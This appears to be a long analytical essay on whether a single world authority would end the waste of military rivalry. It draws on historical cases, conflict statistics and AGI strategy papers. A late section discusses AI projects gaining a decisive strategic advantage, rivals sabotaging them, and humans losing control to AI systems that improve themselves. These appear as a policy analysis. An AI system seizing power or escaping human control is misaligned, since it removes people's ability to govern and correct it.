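He warns against being reassured by the present, when countries can keep policies that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. They can do so because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for any one set of practices to drive out the rest. If growth reached physical limits, population might catch up with it and competition would have more time to drive out weaker practices. He is arguing that competitive pressure could return after a long absence, but this doesn't show that arms spending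 would return with it.

### A small percentage for ever

Whether the waste persists matters far more than its size in any one year. Suppose that a civilisation produces 100 units a year and rivalry permanently consumes 5 of them. After 200 years, the rivalry has wasted as much as a single war that destroys ten years of output, after which the civilisation recovers and never fights again, and the rivalry's losses keep growing.

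| Period | Share lost to a permanent 5 per cent overhead | Share lost to the single war |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 5% | 10% |
| 200 years | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 5% | 0.001% |

The war is worse for the people who live through it and for their grandchildren. After two centuries the overhead has caused the greater total loss. Over a million years the loss from the war is hardly noticeable, while the overhead still takes one unit in every twenty. If the civilisation eventually reached 10²² stars, the overhead would use up the equivalent of 500 billion billion of them.

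The comparison holds only if the war happens once and civilisation survives it. A war of the same size every 200 years would amount to a permanent overhead of 5 per cent, and a war that ended civilisation would destroy everything still to come.

Even a war that civilisation survives could have permanent effects if it happened at the wrong time. Sandberg warns that colonists who travel far enough apart can no longer enforce rules on each other, so bad rules made before they separate could cause great waste that no one could later correct. He cites earlier work arguing that most of the value of resources comes from using them in the very distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation from the same energy. On that view, a conflict that led people to use up resources early could reduce the value of those resources by a factor of 10³⁰. This factor measures computation,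 so someone who valued other things might estimate the loss differently.

Not everyone has reason to care about losing 5 per cent of the stars. The loss matters in proportion to its size only to people who think that twice as many resources would allow twice as much good. Someone who thinks a few galaxies would be plenty can ignore it and worry only about disasters that leave nothing.

The saving also has to last as long as the waste would have. Assadi points out that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life. While it lasted, its administration and policing would also use up resources, as conflict does. A singleton that used 6 per cent of its resources to run itself would lose more than rivals who wasted 5 per cent on conflict.

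No published work estimates what share of its resources a world of independent powers would lose to rivalry over the very long run. Online discussions contain a few informal guesses about related questions, but without calculations. Bostrom says that whether the gains from coordination outweigh a singleton's extra bureaucracy depends on the kind of singleton and on how severe the problems are, and he quantifies neither the gains nor the bureaucracy. Hanson models who would win the race but doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources would remain. The 5 per cent in the table is therefore only an illustration. Today's military burden is a figure for one planet in one year, and the share lost in a settled galaxy could be many times larger or close to zero.

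## Would fighting and its costs end under one authority?

The opening example's guess that two merged powers could police themselves for 2 out of every 100 assumed that nearly everyone would accept the new arrangement. An authority has to keep order and protect itself even in a quiet year. Its members may rebel or try to leave. People will also fight over who runs it, and the more power it has, the more they stand to gain by winning.

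Governments already pay most of the cost of keeping order, because they fund police, courts and prisons on top of their armies, and unification would do little to change that spending. In 2022 the members of the European Union spent 1.7 per cent of GDP on public order and safety and 1.3 per cent on defence, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. China's published spending on domestic security has exceeded its defence budget in most years since about 2010, although the domestic figure covers traffic police as well as the surveillance of dissidents.

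The added cost depends on how many people refuse to obey. American military planners have long used a rule of thumb of about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants of a region in revolt. If a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in such regions, holding them would take about 16 million troops, compared with the roughly 20 million now on active service in all the world's armies. If only one person in a hundred did, 1.6 million would be enough. The rule is crude, and a force with good information might need fewer people, but the comparison suggests that the saving on arms would depend heavily on how many people accepted the authority.

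### Waltz's objection

Kenneth Waltz blamed war on the lack of anything to prevent it, but in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he argued that world government was a poor remedy. States will not entrust their security to a central agency that can't protect them. If the states are strong, the agency must be stronger still, or it can't protect any of them from the others. But the stronger it is, the more each state could gain by controlling it, and the more each has to fear if someone else does. States that expected a world government would therefore arm for a struggle over it, which is why Waltz called the prospect "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

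The contest model gives rough numbers for this. The prize is now control of a world authority, and its value is fixed, whatever the factions spend. If two factions compete for it, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns (m = 1), each does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it. If the authority collected only 2 per cent of world output and the winner could keep it all, the struggle would consume 1 per cent of output. If it collected 30 per cent, as many national governments do, the struggle would consume 15 per cent, six times what the world now spends on its armies.

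Defenders of world government reply that an authority with a secure monopoly of force would face few challengers, because few people start a war they are sure to lose. In the model, this means a gun is more effective in the hands of whoever already holds power and has the heavy weapons, the communications and the tax records.

| Challenger's guns needed to match one of the holder's | Spending by both sides, as a share of the prize | Challenger's chance of winning |
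|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% |

If one side had a ten-to-one advantage, a prize worth 30 per cent of output would still lead to spending of about 5 per cent, twice today's military burden. At a hundred to one, spending would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Waltz accepted much the same point about ordinary states, whose citizens need not prepare to defend themselves because public agencies do it for them.

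The reply works only while somebody has the advantage. Nobody has it while the authority is still forming, the period Waltz was writing about, and it can disappear when a ruler dies without an accepted heir or the army divides. Institutions can also reduce the value of winning power. A party that loses an election in a stable democracy expects to keep its property and run again, so control of the government is worth far less to it than the whole budget. The model leaves this out, so it probably overstates the struggle, as it overstated arms spending between states.

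### Rome, China, Japan and the United States

Waltz noted that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states, naming the Taiping war in China and the American Civil War. Both countries had also had long periods of internal peace, as had Rome and Japan, so each of the four is some evidence both for and against the claim that a single authority ends fighting.

When the future emperor Augustus defeated Mark Antony in 31 BC, the two had about 60 legions between them. Augustus kept 28. For most of the next 260 years the peoples around the Mediterranean did not fight one another, apart from provincial revolts, such as those in Judaea, and wars over the throne, the worst of them in 68–69 and 193–197. The remaining army had perhaps 300,000 men in an empire of some 60 million people, and on most estimates it took at least half of the imperial budget. Much of the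 army faced enemies beyond the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates, so only part of this spending went to keeping internal order.

But Rome's frontier armies also made emperors. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, murdered him and auctioned the throne. The winner, Didius Julianus, offered each guardsman 25,000 sesterces and reigned for about nine weeks before a general marched on Rome. More than twenty men held the throne between 235 and 284, and most died violently. For some of those years the empire was split into three. Unification had ended wars between Mediterranean states, but not wars for control of the empire. Nobody knows how many people these civil wars killed, because ancient casualty figures are unreliable.

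China had similarly long intervals of peace, but much deadlier wars interrupted them. Under the Qing dynasty the Chinese heartland went from 1681 to 1796 without a major war, and its population roughly doubled. Around 1800 the dynasty kept about 800,000 soldiers, or two to three for every 1,000 people, close to the world's ratio today. The White Lotus revolt, which began in 1796, cost the treasury more than 100 million ounces of silver, at least two years' revenue. In 1850 Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, began the Taiping rebellion. His followers took Nanjing in 1853 and held it as their capital for eleven years.

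The most common estimate among historians is that the Taiping war killed 20 to 30 million people. Estimates run from about 10 million to more than 70 million, because they rest on comparing unreliable population registers, and hunger and disease caused most of the deaths. Even the lowest estimate roughly equals the death toll of the First World War. The Qing no longer had a secure monopoly of force when the rebellion broke out. Their regular armies performed so badly that the court let provincial officials raise their own armies and taxes, and those officials kept much of their new power afterwards. Earlier dynasties had lost control in much the same way, usually after two or three centuries.

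Tokugawa Japan is the best case for the reply to Waltz. The Tokugawa family won power after more than a century of war between regional lords, and its government, the shogunate, ruled from 1603. After it crushed a revolt at Shimabara in 1638, the country had no large-scale fighting until the 1860s. The shoguns kept this peace through an expensive system of control, which they made the lords pay for. Each lord could keep only one castle in his domain. He had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave his wife and heir there permanently as hostages. The journeys and the Edo mansions took half or more of many lords' cash income. Samurai and their families, about 6 per cent of the population, continued to receive stipends as a warrior class even though there were no wars to fight.

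Unification thus ended the wars, but much of the cost of preparing for them remained. It is also doubtful whether the shogunate was a singleton. It could move a lord or confiscate his land, but it levied no regular tax on the 260 or so domains, which kept their own armies and laws. Two of those domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the alliance that overthrew it in 1868. That war killed about 8,000 people, very few for a change of regime in a country of more than 30 million. One possible reason, based on Waltz's argument, is that the shogunate's limited powers over the domains made control of it less worth fighting for.

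The United States saved far more on arms. In 1860 its regular army had about 16,000 men, or one for every 2,000 inhabitants, and most of them served on the western frontier. France had about twenty times as many soldiers per head. Oceans and weak neighbours explain some of the difference, but the thirty-three states also had no need to arm against one another, despite their long common borders. Then Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won the presidency without carrying any slave state, and seven of those states left the Union before he took office.

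Jeffrey Jensen and his colleagues used complete census returns to estimate that the US Civil War killed 698,000 people (*New estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records*, 2024). This is higher than the conventional figure of 618,000 but lower than another recent estimate of about 750,000. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, Jensen's team put excess mortality at 13.1 per cent for white men in the Southern states and 4.9 per cent in the North.

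The secession also resembles Fearon's commitment problem. In early 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment to permanently protect slavery in the states that had it. But the free states were growing faster, and Southern leaders did not trust a promise that depended on the restraint of a future majority. Sharing a government had not solved the problem, because they feared that government.

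The economists Claudia Goldin and Frank Lewis put the direct cost of the American Civil War at about $6.7 billion in 1860 prices, roughly a year and a half of national output. Spread over the 237 years since 1789, one such war costs about 0.6 per cent of output a year, well below the 2.5 per cent that the world spends on arms. This comparison counts only resources, not the deaths or the freedom of the four million people whose enslavement the war ended.

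These four cases are not a fair sample. People remember Rome because it lasted, while Alexander's empire began to break up almost as soon as he died in 323 BC. None of the four governed the world, either. Foreign enemies forced Rome and China to keep large armies on distant frontiers, and generals used those armies to seize power. Rebels could also hope for foreign help, as the Confederacy hoped for British recognition. A world authority would have no frontiers to defend and no foreign sponsors of rebellion, but it would also lack a common enemy, which often holds a union together.

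All four governments also depended on people willing to fight for them. Guardsmen sold the Roman throne, and more than a quarter of the American army's officers left to join the Confederacy. If a future authority could put down revolts with machines that never changed sides, its advantage over challengers might last far longer than theirs did.

### Wars between states and within them

Each of today's nearly 200 states is itself a unified authority, so current conflicts also give some evidence of how often unification fails to keep the peace. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counts a conflict as state-based if at least one side is a state and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year (Our World in Data, *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region*, 2025). The programme's latest release, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since its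 records began in 1946. Only eight were between states, although that too was a record. Most of the rest were governments fighting rebels in their own countries. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) adds that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, and that Myanmar alone had five civil conflicts.

Deaths divide differently from year to year. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths, so in that year interstate war was much the larger killer. Over a longer period the order reverses. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), now updated to the end of 2025, gives these totals from the Uppsala data:

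| Type of violence, 1989–2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Between a state and rebels | 2.1 million |
| Attacks on civilians by states or armed groups | 1.3 million |
| Between states | 510,000 |
| Between armed groups, with no state involved | 400,000 |

Wars between states caused about one death in eight. These figures leave out deaths from disease and hunger caused by the fighting, which can add greatly to the toll.

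A world authority could prevent more than an eighth of the killing, because rivalry between states also contributes to civil wars. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reports that state support for armed groups in other countries became more common over the previous decade. A world without rival states would have no such sponsors, though nobody has worked out how many of the 2.1 million deaths this would have prevented.

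The choice of period matters even more. The Uppsala totals start in 1989, so they miss both world wars. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) counted 34.0 million battle dead for 1900 to 1980, of whom 29.2 million, or 86 per cent, died in international wars.

### Governments that kill their own subjects

Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, was more interested in deaths outside battle. He used the word "democide" for a government's deliberate killing of unarmed people, including deaths in labour camps and in famines the government intended. His figures separate a government's own subjects from foreigners, the distinction that matters here. The rounded figures below combine his counts of democide and battle deaths.

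| Deaths, in millions | Within states | Across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Battle dead, 1900–80 | 4.8 | 29.2 |
| Democide, 1900–87 | 129.9 | 39.3 |
| Total | 134.8 | 68.5 |

If these figures are right, governments killed nearly four times as many of their own subjects as died in the century's battles. Even if one counts the foreign civilians whom governments killed, violence within states killed about twice as many people as violence across borders.

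Many scholars doubt Rummel's figures. Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, wrote that he almost always chose numbers skewed towards the highest guesses, though she credits him with reporting the full range of estimates. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić compared Rummel's total for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research there and found the total much too high and largely based on hearsay and the claims of biased authors. Dulić also rejects Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Yugoslavia makes up less than 1 per cent of Rummel's overall total, but he used the same method everywhere.

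The Soviet figures matter far more. Rummel put deaths in the Soviet labour camps at 39.5 million, but the Soviet records available to historians since about 1990 list fewer than two million under Stalin. The records are incomplete, but few historians now think the true number was near Rummel's. Cutting his figure for Soviet subjects from 55 million to 10 million would lower the total for killing within states from 135 million to 90 million.

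Other changes push the total up. Rummel originally left out China's famine of 1958–62 because he did not think the government had intended it. He changed his mind in 2005, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2005) printed his explanation. On his University of Hawaii website, *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million deaths for the famine and 50 million for colonial rule, where he had previously counted 870,000, which raised his world total for the century from 174 million to 262 million. Since one decision about intent can move the total by 38 million, we can safely conclude only that governments killing their own subjects and wars between states caused deaths of roughly the same order, and it would be hard to argue that the first was negligible.

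Rummel says in *20th Century Democide* (the online version of his first chapter) that most democides happen during or just after wars and revolutions, so a world without interstate war might have seen fewer of them. The Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany together account for 70 per cent of his original total. Rustad reports that governments killed almost 5,900 people in deliberate attacks on civilians in 2025, while Rummel's figures imply an average of about 1.5 million subjects a year between 1900 and 1987. Uppsala's definition is much narrower than Rummel's, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

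Rummel's explanation was that "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely", which would count heavily against a world authority. Harff disagrees. She argues that a regime's power permits mass killing but is not its root cause, and points out that Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian states, executes people only in the hundreds. In her reading, the largest death tolls came from regimes that tried to remake society to fit an ideology. She also cites Benjamin Valentino and colleagues, who found that mass killing is most likely in civil wars where a regime faces a major armed challenge. A world authority facing a serious rebellion would be in that position, so the risks of civil war and massacre would tend to rise together.

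## How could a single order come about, and what would it cost to create?

Governments could create a single world authority by agreement, one power could conquer the rest, or someone could gain such a technological lead that resistance became hopeless. Suppose the authority saved 2 per cent of world output every year, but creating it took a war with a one-off cost of a year and a half of world output, the same share of output that the American Civil War cost the United States. Leaving aside the deaths, the saving would take 75 years to make up for the war, or 150 on average if the war had only an even chance of producing a lasting union. A treaty might repay its cost within a year or two, so agreement is by far the cheapest route, but the one serious attempt to put the strongest weapons under a common authority failed within months.

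### Agreement

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic weapons to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry worldwide, from the uranium mines onwards, and would inspect and license the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the roughly nine it had. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have had no army and states would have kept their other weapons.

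Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the world's only bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Either way, one side had to move first and rely on a promise that nobody could enforce, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Soviet leaders also expected the Americans and their friends to outvote them in the new authority. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August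 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented it, and President Truman told Baruch that the United States should keep its weapons until it was sure that others could not arm.

Alexander Wendt thinks that such failures only delay the outcome. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) he argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and that those who are refused will fight for it. Meanwhile weapons become more destructive, so refusing them becomes more dangerous. He describes five stages, in which each of the first four breaks down because it leaves someone unprotected:

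1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anyone.
2. In a society of states, governments accept one another's sovereignty but may still go to war.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the rules.
4. Under collective security, all defend each, but any member can withdraw.
5. In a world state, members can no longer withdraw, so the protection is reliable and the struggle for recognition has nothing left to drive it.

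The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that an inevitable end leaves no room for choice, when people could decide to stop at an earlier stage. Wendt allows that human decisions affect the path and the pace, but Shannon's point seems strong, because many peoples who have fought for recognition since 1945 wanted a state of their own, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Wendt also relies on war becoming more destructive, but this can weaken the case for merging. In the example of the two powers that must arm to deter each other, a more destructive war makes attack less attractive, so they need fewer arms and have less to gain from merging.

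William Riker's *Federalism* (1964) concluded that independent governments had formed lasting federations only when they faced a military or diplomatic threat from outside or saw a chance to expand. This is another reason to doubt that a world federation would form, because it would have no outsiders to fear. A shared danger, such as nuclear war, could take the place of an outside threat if people came to see it that way.

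### Conquest

Fearon models how much states must arm to keep the peace. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, an undated working paper, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend his model to the wars that follow when no amount of arms is enough. They describe the balance between attack and defence by a single ratio, the number of units of a defender's arms that one unit of an attacker's arms can match. If the ratio is 3, a defender needs three times as many arms as the attacker for an even chance of winning, while a ratio below 1 favours the defender.

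This number also determines how long a war lasts. In their model, a war is a series of operations, each of which either ends the war or bogs down and requires another. When attack and defence are equally strong, half of all operations bog down, and the average war takes two operations. When attack is ten times stronger, one operation in eleven bogs down, and the average is 1.1. When defence is ten times stronger, the average is 11 operations.

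Suppose again that two powers each have an income of 100 a year and can each add 10 units of arms before the other notices. This time, every operation does damage that costs the world 10 a year forever, and the winner takes everything that remains. The numbers are invented and the example is simpler than the paper's model, but it follows the same logic.

| Defender's units that one attacker's unit can match | What happens | Joint income left, out of 200 |
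|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Peace, with each spending about 1 on arms | 198 |
| 0.5 | Peace, with each spending about 7 | 186 |
| 0.6 | War, with 2.7 operations on average | 173 |
| 1 | War, with 2 operations | 180 |
| 10 | War, with 1.1 operations | 189 |

Welfare is U-shaped: income is highest when defence is strong, falls as attack becomes easier, and then rises again. At first the powers can keep the peace by arming more heavily. Once the ease of attack reaches a value somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, no amount of arms deters an attack and war becomes certain. Beyond that point, stronger attack means shorter wars and smaller armies, because who strikes first begins to matter more than who has the larger force. Napoleon invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and reached Berlin in 19 days. By contrast, he assembled 685,000 for Russia, where distance and poor farmland favoured the defenders, and lost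 most of them.

The last row of the table leaves slightly more than the second, 189 against 186. A quick, decisive war can therefore beat a costly peace, because the winner never has to arm against the loser again. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) makes a similar argument about actual wars, and attributes the Iraq War to the cost of the arming that peace required. Bressler and colleagues rank federation above conquest because it ends the rivalry without a war, but they expect commitment problems and national loyalties to prevent it in many cases. In the example, federation would leave the full 200, less the cost of running the union.

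The total of 189 does not reflect the fact that, before the war, each power has an even chance of ending up with nothing. It is also the same whether the winner shares its gains with the defeated population or enslaves it. The model measures the welfare of states, so deaths count only as part of the cost of an operation.

The paper's main historical cases are Japan and China. Toyotomi Hideyoshi used siege cannon and a permanent army to subdue castles that had protected Japan's warlords for a century, and the long Tokugawa peace eventually followed. But Hideyoshi had promised his followers more conquests and had a quarter of a million men with nothing to do, so in 1592 he sent many of them to invade Korea, in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people and perhaps millions. In China, the king of Qin conquered his rivals in nine years and became the first emperor in 221 BC. His dynasty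 collapsed within about fifteen years, and the Han dynasty reunified the country only after another civil war. The model assumes that a victor can stop paying for arms, but neither conqueror could.

Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be, and that much of the suffering in past wars came from invasions the attacker expected to win quickly. Their examples include the invasions of Korea by Japan in 1592, Serbia by Austria-Hungary in 1914, the Soviet Union by Germany in 1941, South Korea by North Korea in 1950 and Iran by Iraq in 1980. Coe's main case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows the same problem. An American official put its likely cost at $50 to 60 billion beforehand, and the United States spent more than ten times that. A leader may therefore believe he is in the last row of the table when he is in the third.

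The authors also say their analysis does not favour conquering the whole world. Oceans and mountains make it hard to hold distant territory, and nine states have nuclear weapons. In the example, if a war cost the world more than 100 a year, even a certain victory would leave the winner with less than the 100 it had in peacetime. The authors call this a Pyrrhic victory and think it may describe war against many states today. Against a nuclear power, however, victory would be Pyrrhic only while the victim of a surprise attack could still strike back, and a large enough technological lead might prevent that.

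### A technological lead

The United States had something close to such a lead between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. It did not use this lead to take over the world. Its stock of bombs was small for most of that time, and few Americans wanted another war. To create a single order, a lead therefore has to be very large and its holder willing to exploit it.

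In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how AGI might produce a single order. They assume that the first project to build AGI can make the system do what the project wants. The project's governing board would then by default control that system and its successors. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. It could build an army of machines, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. Whether to hand power back would be its own choice. It would have become a de facto world government without conquering anyone or signing a treaty.

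Whether this happens depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have time to copy it or to intervene. If it improved fast but soon reached a limit, the leader's advantage might be too small for dominance. And if the project relied on other countries' chip factories, those countries could demand a share of control. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that the evidence cannot rule out progress that is very fast, long-lasting and concentrated. There is some sign that such a process is beginning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI agents already do a crucial part of the programming in AI development, but also cites sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow everything down.

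MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely of the possible leaders to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. No higher authority could do this to a government project, but foreign governments could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, unless they received a copy of the system. A coalition would be harder to resist, since it could include every country in the chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because its members could oppose one another's abuses. They would limit the coalition's first constitution to a fixed term. A reader of the forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), replied that democratic institutions have never been tested when officials could seize so much power so quickly.

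### Could a country simply outgrow the others?

Military dominance is not the only way to turn a lead into supremacy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a country that harms nobody and just grows faster. Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But once machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's output after time t is

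Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for every country. At any moment, the country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one country begins with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world, acting as a single bloc, has 40. By the time the larger has multiplied its output by nearly 200, the smaller has only tripled, and the larger produces 99 per cent of everything.

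Davidson then considers the objection that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose to the other three quarters if they traded with one another. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the lead in AI might give the United States that share. Britain's weight in the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would reduce everyone's output for a time, perhaps to a third, but a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover.

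Davidson worries most that countries that fall behind can copy the leader. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping to build robots abroad, which would then build more robots there. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid its own firms from making much of that profit. Davidson thinks outgrowing the world would take a large, well-coordinated effort, most plausibly by an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian states behind, or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

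A reply in the LessWrong thread *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would become much harder if AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, because there would be no human staff to leak secrets or be recruited as spies. The writer thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. The two sides disagree mainly about how long secrets would last, and nobody has evidence from a world in which machines do the research.

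A bloc that succeeded might not stay united. If 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that a single government could prevent its own provinces from breaking away.

A single company would find all this much harder. He imagines one with a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings at the start. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion of capital in the rest of the world, it would have to double its stock every month. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects capital to double about once a year just after AGI, though he later considered it more likely if software improved very rapidly first.

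### Would rivals stand by?

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries might use force to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think they almost certainly would. A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it would have the other states at its mercy, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, so the other states have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply, and finally use missiles.

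*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it is already the default. Satellites could see a superintelligence project in the American desert, and the project probably could not survive a missile attack. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. If the paper is right, the technological route is mostly closed, because each power can stop the others from completing their attempts.

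The stand-off lasts only while sabotage remains easy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threatened sabotage as a possible default but expresses considerable uncertainty about its stability. Such a threat also requires knowing when a rival has come too close, and AI progress is much harder to measure than missiles are to count.

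*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear deterrence might not carry over to AI. In its model of a nuclear stand-off, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage if some survive. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.1, the prize must exceed 910. In its model of the race for AGI, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. Both sides therefore have reason to hurry, since waiting doesn't protect them from the harm everyone suffers if the leader loses control of its system.

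The assumption that the loser can't retaliate is doubtful while it still has submarines with nuclear missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects even a superintelligence to struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. Other analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues add that this fear alone could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A technological takeover might therefore do almost no damage if the lead were overwhelming and nobody noticed in time, but as much damage as a nuclear war if rivals noticed and panicked.

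The race could also end with AI systems in control instead of a government. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if people let AI systems improve themselves at full speed. They note that in 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above one in ten. On average, a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is as large a loss as a rivalry that wastes 10 per cent of all resources for ever, which is twice the overhead used earlier to illustrate the long-run losses from conflict.

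This route could be safer if rivals agreed to build the system together or not to build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how damaging racing must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* judges a coalition more feasible than a United Nations project, which a veto could block as the Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan. But it considers a coalition less legitimate and less likely to include China, and excluding China could restart the race or lead to war. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer the countries left out a large share of the benefits and credible assurances of their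 sovereignty, but those countries would have to trust a coalition that might soon be strong enough to break its promises.

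## Why might a world authority become a tyranny?

An authority strong enough to stop every war would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. Immanuel Kant thought this a good reason to keep states separate, although he hated war. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues that standing armies should eventually disappear, because they frighten neighbours into raising larger ones, until peace costs more than a short war and governments attack to escape the expense. In theory, Kant thought, states should submit to common laws, as individuals had, and form a single state that would eventually include every nation. Since states refused, he proposed a "negative surrogate", a federation of free states that would keep the peace among themselves without obeying a common government. He admitted that it would always be in danger of breaking down.

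Kant still preferred this weak federation to a "universal monarchy", in which one power had absorbed all the others. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy. He hoped for a peace based on a balance between powers in "their most vigorous competition", unlike the peace that despots make on "the graveyard of freedom".

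Scholars disagree about what exactly Kant feared. Pauline Kleingeld takes him to object only to unification by force, and her *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the despotism of a world state that some powers impose on others. Bo Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024) replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and still expected them to reform. In Fang's reading, reform depends on ordinary people discussing public affairs and learning to judge them. A king with rivals has to leave his subjects enough freedom for trade and industry, because these pay for his armies, and the same freedom lets them educate themselves. A world ruler would have no such reason to allow this freedom, and most people would find the affairs of a world state too remote to discuss.

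### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument with evidence that Kant lacked. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. He defines these as regimes that tried to remake human nature, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Ordinary dictatorships, which demand less of their subjects, have often lasted.

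Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only because it lost a war. Caplan finds no serious opposition to Hitler inside the country once he was dictator. In the Soviet Union and China, Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better. This contradicts the common view that such systems fail because they work badly. Reform came because the old leader died and his successors were unwilling to go on accepting the human toll. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the Soviet leadership chose in 1985, began reforms that ended with the collapse of the state.

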